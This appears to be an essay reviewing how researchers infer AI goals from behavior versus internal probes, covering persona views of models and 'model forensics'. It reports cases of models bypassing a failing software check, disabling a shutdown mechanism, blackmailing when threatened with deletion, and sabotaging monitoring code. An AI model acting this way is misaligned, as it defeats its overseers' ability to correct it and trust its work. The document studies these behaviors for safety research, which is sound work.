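The AI prefers treatment 1 for the original patients whichever internal model it has, but its choice for the new patients depends on the model. No amount of data from the original patients can show which model it has, because the two models differ only for people whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the original data include no such people.

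The observer can still infer that, for the new patients, the advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. Data from more environments would narrow this range. But if the AI learns only that conditions have changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

These results are about the AI's beliefs, because we assumed that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. To extend them to inner misalignment, suppose the AI has its own idea of health, but when the official measure counts a patient as healthy, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. The range then widens to between −64 and +82 points. If we assume nothing about how the two measures are related, the AI could prefer anything.

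The limit applies only to behavior observed in familiar conditions. Someone who could run the medical AI on simulated patients taking the second drug would see what it chooses. The mathematics therefore supports wider testing at least as much as it supports examining the AI's internals. Internal evidence has a clearer advantage if the AI can tell simulated patients from real ones and treats them differently.

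### Goals and abilities

Another argument for internal evidence is that a model may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes this argument against a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues. Under that measure, a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes for that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random.

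The measure gives a score of zero when the agent can't affect the outcome. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good for the mouse, and wandering looks the same as searching. If the mouse is replaced with a stone, the stone can't move toward the cheese even if it wants to. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of zero doesn't show that the goal is absent.

One remedy, from Everitt and colleagues, is to measure an agent's abilities separately and compare its behavior with the best it could do given those abilities. This remedy is itself behavioral, so the confusion between goals and abilities is a good reason to design better tests but doesn't by itself justify reading activations.

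Rajcic and Søgaard are no more confident in probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. This is weak evidence against the probes in earlier sections, which read the activations of a single model, because networks can do the same thing with very different weights. A classifier could therefore fail on the weights even if each network's activations were easy to read.

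Their other examples pose a bigger problem for internal evidence. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the environment. They also cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself. A search for a represented goal could therefore find nothing in a system that reliably reaches its goal.

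The yellow example is less of a problem if the purpose is to predict behavior. A researcher who found a representation of "yellow" inside the mouse couldn't tell whether its goal was cheese, but could predict that it would go wrong in a room full of lemons.

### Judging a model by what it does

The case for behavioral evidence often draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that we can describe any system with outputs as having a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. A common way to exclude such cases, which the paper traces to Dennett, is to ask whether describing the system as having goals helps us explain or understand it.

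On this account, a model has a goal if attributing the goal helps us predict what it does, whether or not researchers find a matching representation. Beckmann and Butlin call the corresponding view of beliefs and desires interpretationism. They contrast it with representationalism, which also requires internal states that play the right role. They cite Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) among those who argue on representationalist grounds that language models can form something like beliefs. By that standard, researchers need more than a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They also have to show that the model uses the representation as a belief, for instance when it reasons from the claim.

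A similar condition applies to goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines having a goal as having a mental state that steers behavior toward actions likely to achieve it. By this definition, a model that represents an objective but never acts on it doesn't have that goal, and the representation poses little direct risk. The definition also suggests that if researchers have decoded a goal, the model's actions should adjust in predictable ways when circumstances change. For example, someone training for the Boston marathon who also wants to avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually.

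Another weakness of internal evidence is that researchers have to interpret what a direction such as "evil" represents. They can recognize that a transfer of money to the wrong account is harmful without interpreting the direction behind it.

Defenders of internal evidence can reasonably reply that a direction the model doesn't use in tests may be used elsewhere. Some models misbehave only when a cue is present, and after the conversation about chakras, steering pushed Gemma's answers the opposite way. A finding that a model doesn't use a direction applies only to the prompts researchers tried.

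However, the same reply applies to almost everything a language model represents, including the villains in its training data, and we can't treat all of it as goals the model might later act on. Researchers need another reason for concern, such as a cue that connects the direction to the model's actions, or an increase in activation along the direction just before the model does something harmful.

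By Dennett's standard, a description is not useful if it fits a model's behavior in every test but fails after release. Supporters of internal evidence and supporters of behavioral evidence should therefore both want to predict what the model will do in new situations. They disagree largely about which evidence predicts this better, and experiments can help settle that.

### Goals that belong to a role

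The arguments so far have treated the model as a single agent. If Marks and colleagues are right that users mostly deal with the Assistant, a character that the network simulates, misalignment would come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The network would represent those traits much as it represents them in human characters, so probes for familiar traits would have a good chance of finding the misalignment. Anthropic already monitors probes for traits such as deception in its pre-release audits.

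An apparent secret goal can also come from the character the model is playing. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with a planted phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. The model probably produced a secret that suited an AI character. The planted phrase also presupposed a secret, so the answer is very weak evidence that Claude had one.

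Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. The main alternatives differ in where goals are located:

| View | Where the goals are | What it predicts about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters that the network simulates | A safe Assistant makes for a safe system |
| Router | Partly in a mechanism that selects characters | A simple goal close to what training rewarded, such as keeping users engaged |
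| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | In the network itself, which wears the Assistant as a mask | The network could override a well-behaved Assistant, especially in unusual situations |

On the router view, a system can deceive people without any character lying. In a hypothetical example, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards knowledgeable answers but also rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A probe that detects lying characters could miss the switch, but a behavioral test asking about other events of 2024 might expose it.

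One experiment suggests that preferences can extend beyond the Assistant's own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which the user promised to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability question, which Claude prefers, and tails meant a request for a script for poisoning a city's water. The model then continued the user's message from the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the scenario, it consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, whereas the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

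This looks like the network's own preference, but Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets the outcomes it prefers. Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference that persists under every persona, which is weak evidence against the shoggoth view, though their linear probes could have missed one.

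What an inner misalignment would act on may change as training changes. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not notice the persona account becoming less accurate that year.

Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity would have a mind, if any does. One candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of hardware. The others are based on personas, either within one conversation or across the model's conversations. Beckmann and Butlin don't forecast misalignment, but the answer affects how far we can generalize from a misaligned conversation. If goals belong to the virtual instance, a goal formed in one conversation may not exist in any other. But if they belong to a persona that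 recurs, bad behavior in one conversation is evidence about every conversation where that persona appears.

Within a conversation, a goal could persist without appearing in the text, because each new token draws on information the model has stored for earlier tokens. In Llama-3-70B, the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. Separate conversations share only the model's weights and any text someone carries over, so a goal that spans them would have to be recreated from the weights or that text.

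### Noise or two roles

If preferences can belong to roles, researchers have to be careful about averaging answers. If a model picks A over B with probability 0.6 and its answers are independent, a majority of 101 answers will favor A about 98% of the time. But if the model picks A 90% of the time in one role and 10% of the time in another, pooling equal numbers of answers from the two roles gives A 50% of the time. This hides both preferences, as it does when a model has opposite preferences under two wordings.

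We can tell these cases apart by checking how often pairs of answers agree:

| Case | A's share of pooled answers | Agreement within a role | Agreement between roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, leaning toward A | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite preferences in two roles | 50% | 82% | 18% |

For one-token answers, noise can be distinguished from opposite preferences using the output scores from a single run in each role. At a temperature of 1, the margin for A over B is about 0.4 in both roles in the noisy case. With opposite preferences, it is about 2.2 in one role and −2.2 in the other.

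These checks require researchers to know which role gave each answer. If they don't, repeated runs of each prompt can still show that the prompts fall into two groups, but not what separates the groups. Activations may help, since they often vary with the role. But a probe trained on the pooled choices would learn the same false tie. Gilg and colleagues also warn about probes trained under one persona to detect harmful behavior, because what a direction encodes can change with the persona.

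The 98% figure depends on the answers being independent. Suppose instead that all 101 answers depend on one ambiguous word in the prompt, which the model interprets the same way every time. If that interpretation favors A with probability 0.6, the majority also favors A only 60% of the time, and more runs won't help. Even with a correlation of just 0.1 between answers, 101 answers are equivalent to only about 9 independent ones, and the majority favors A about 73% of the time.

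A role affects the results in much the same way as the ambiguous word. If every run uses the default Assistant, the majority answer can be a very reliable measure of what the Assistant prefers but provide no evidence about other roles. Researchers should therefore vary the wording and the role as well as the random seed, and look at the results for each separately before combining them.

### Four combinations of internals and behavior

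A model's internal goals and its behavior can each be coherent or incoherent. Internal goals are coherent here if the same objective influences the model's choices across contexts. The four combinations carry different risks when something has gone wrong:

| Internal goals | Behavior | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Coherent | Sustained pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Coherent | Incoherent | A bad goal that becomes effective once the model is more reliable |
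| Incoherent | Coherent | Good behavior that breaks down in unfamiliar situations |
| Incoherent | Incoherent | Accidents |

When a model's internal representations and behavior are both coherent, the model fits the usual picture of inner misalignment. Behavioral tests should easily reveal the problem, unless the model pursues its goal by behaving well whenever it is being tested.

A model with a coherent bad goal may behave incoherently because it makes too many slips to achieve anything. The incoherence could be temporary, because a more capable model may make fewer slips. Developers could also remove the slips by accident. For example, a system that polls a model 101 times and follows the majority raises a 60% inclination to 98%, whether the inclination is good or bad. Internal evidence might give the most warning in such cases, because behavior alone makes the goal look weaker than it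 is.

A model can also behave coherently without pursuing a single goal. The network that switches between Alice and Bob consistently denies knowing about the Olympics, although neither character is trying to hide anything. A model might behave well through a similar collection of separate habits, and researchers looking for one misaligned objective would find nothing. Behavioral tests are a good guide to such a model in the situations they cover, but we have less reason to expect the same behavior elsewhere.

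When neither is coherent, the damage comes from unpredictable mistakes. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to become more prominent as models take on longer tasks. They argue that this makes it relatively more important to study flawed training objectives and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But their evidence is about what share of a model's error is random. Even if that share is 95%, the other 5% could come from a consistent tendency to disable oversight, and a model pursuing a goal might adapt to safeguards in a way that random errors don't.

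### Investigating one bad action

Developers may have to judge a model from one alarming incident. *Why did my model do that?* describes a hypothetical coding agent that has put a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that accompanies a research paper, calls the follow-up investigation "model forensics". It counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it.

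If a model deleted oversight code because it was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. But a model that deleted the code on purpose would look for a way around the filter.

*Model Incrimination* describes six practice environments in which models behave in concerning ways, and a two-step protocol for investigating that behavior. Investigators start by generating hypotheses, and according to the post, the first ones usually come from the model's written reasoning. They then change one part of the situation at a time and rerun the model to test each hypothesis's predictions.

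In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its changes, but the library already contained many errors that made the check fail. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take.

The investigators tested three predictions:

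- If Kimi was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did.
- If Kimi knew that the developer would object, it should try to hide what it had done. When it could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating.

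They conclude that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they acknowledge that they could easily be wrong. The evidence against misalignment is weaker than the evidence for laziness. A model can knowingly break an instruction without trying to hide it, so the lack of a cover-up doesn't show that Kimi didn't know it was breaking one. Its answers as an outsider suggest that it understood what the task required. By the post's own definition, this case may be closer to misalignment than the conclusion implies, although Kimi also told itself that its approach was more proper than the user's.

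The post lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. The behavior disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Self-preservation explains this poorly, since a model trying to survive would have had the same reason to disable the mechanism under the clearer instructions.

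Other cases are less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when threatened with deletion, but in only 18% after researchers removed a line asking it to consider what its situation meant for its goals. That line clearly mattered, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%. In another test, Kimi stopped copying known answers into its solution once it had to write down after each turn whether it might be doing so. The post attributes the copying to poor judgment, but Kimi may also have taken the requirement as a sign that someone was checking.

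Investigators need cases with a known motive to test whether forensics works. The post describes a payment task with two versions. In the first, the model has secret instructions to send money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. In the second, the model pays the friend normally, and the investigators then edit the record so that the misspelled address appears throughout. Although the payment looks the same in both records, a good method should incriminate only the model with the secret instructions.

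The method also requires investigators to recreate the incident and read the model's reasoning. A capable misaligned model may act only where it has a plausible excuse, and it may recognize a follow-up test. According to the post, forensics is likely to work on powerful systems but unlikely to work on superintelligent ones.

Activations could show whether the model represented the user's disapproval when it acted, but even that might not be conclusive. The post notes that one part of a network could drive an action while another represents it as wrong, with no single state that amounts to knowing the action is wrong and taking it anyway. To avoid this problem, the post treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain the model's behavior across many contexts, which is close to Dennett's standard.
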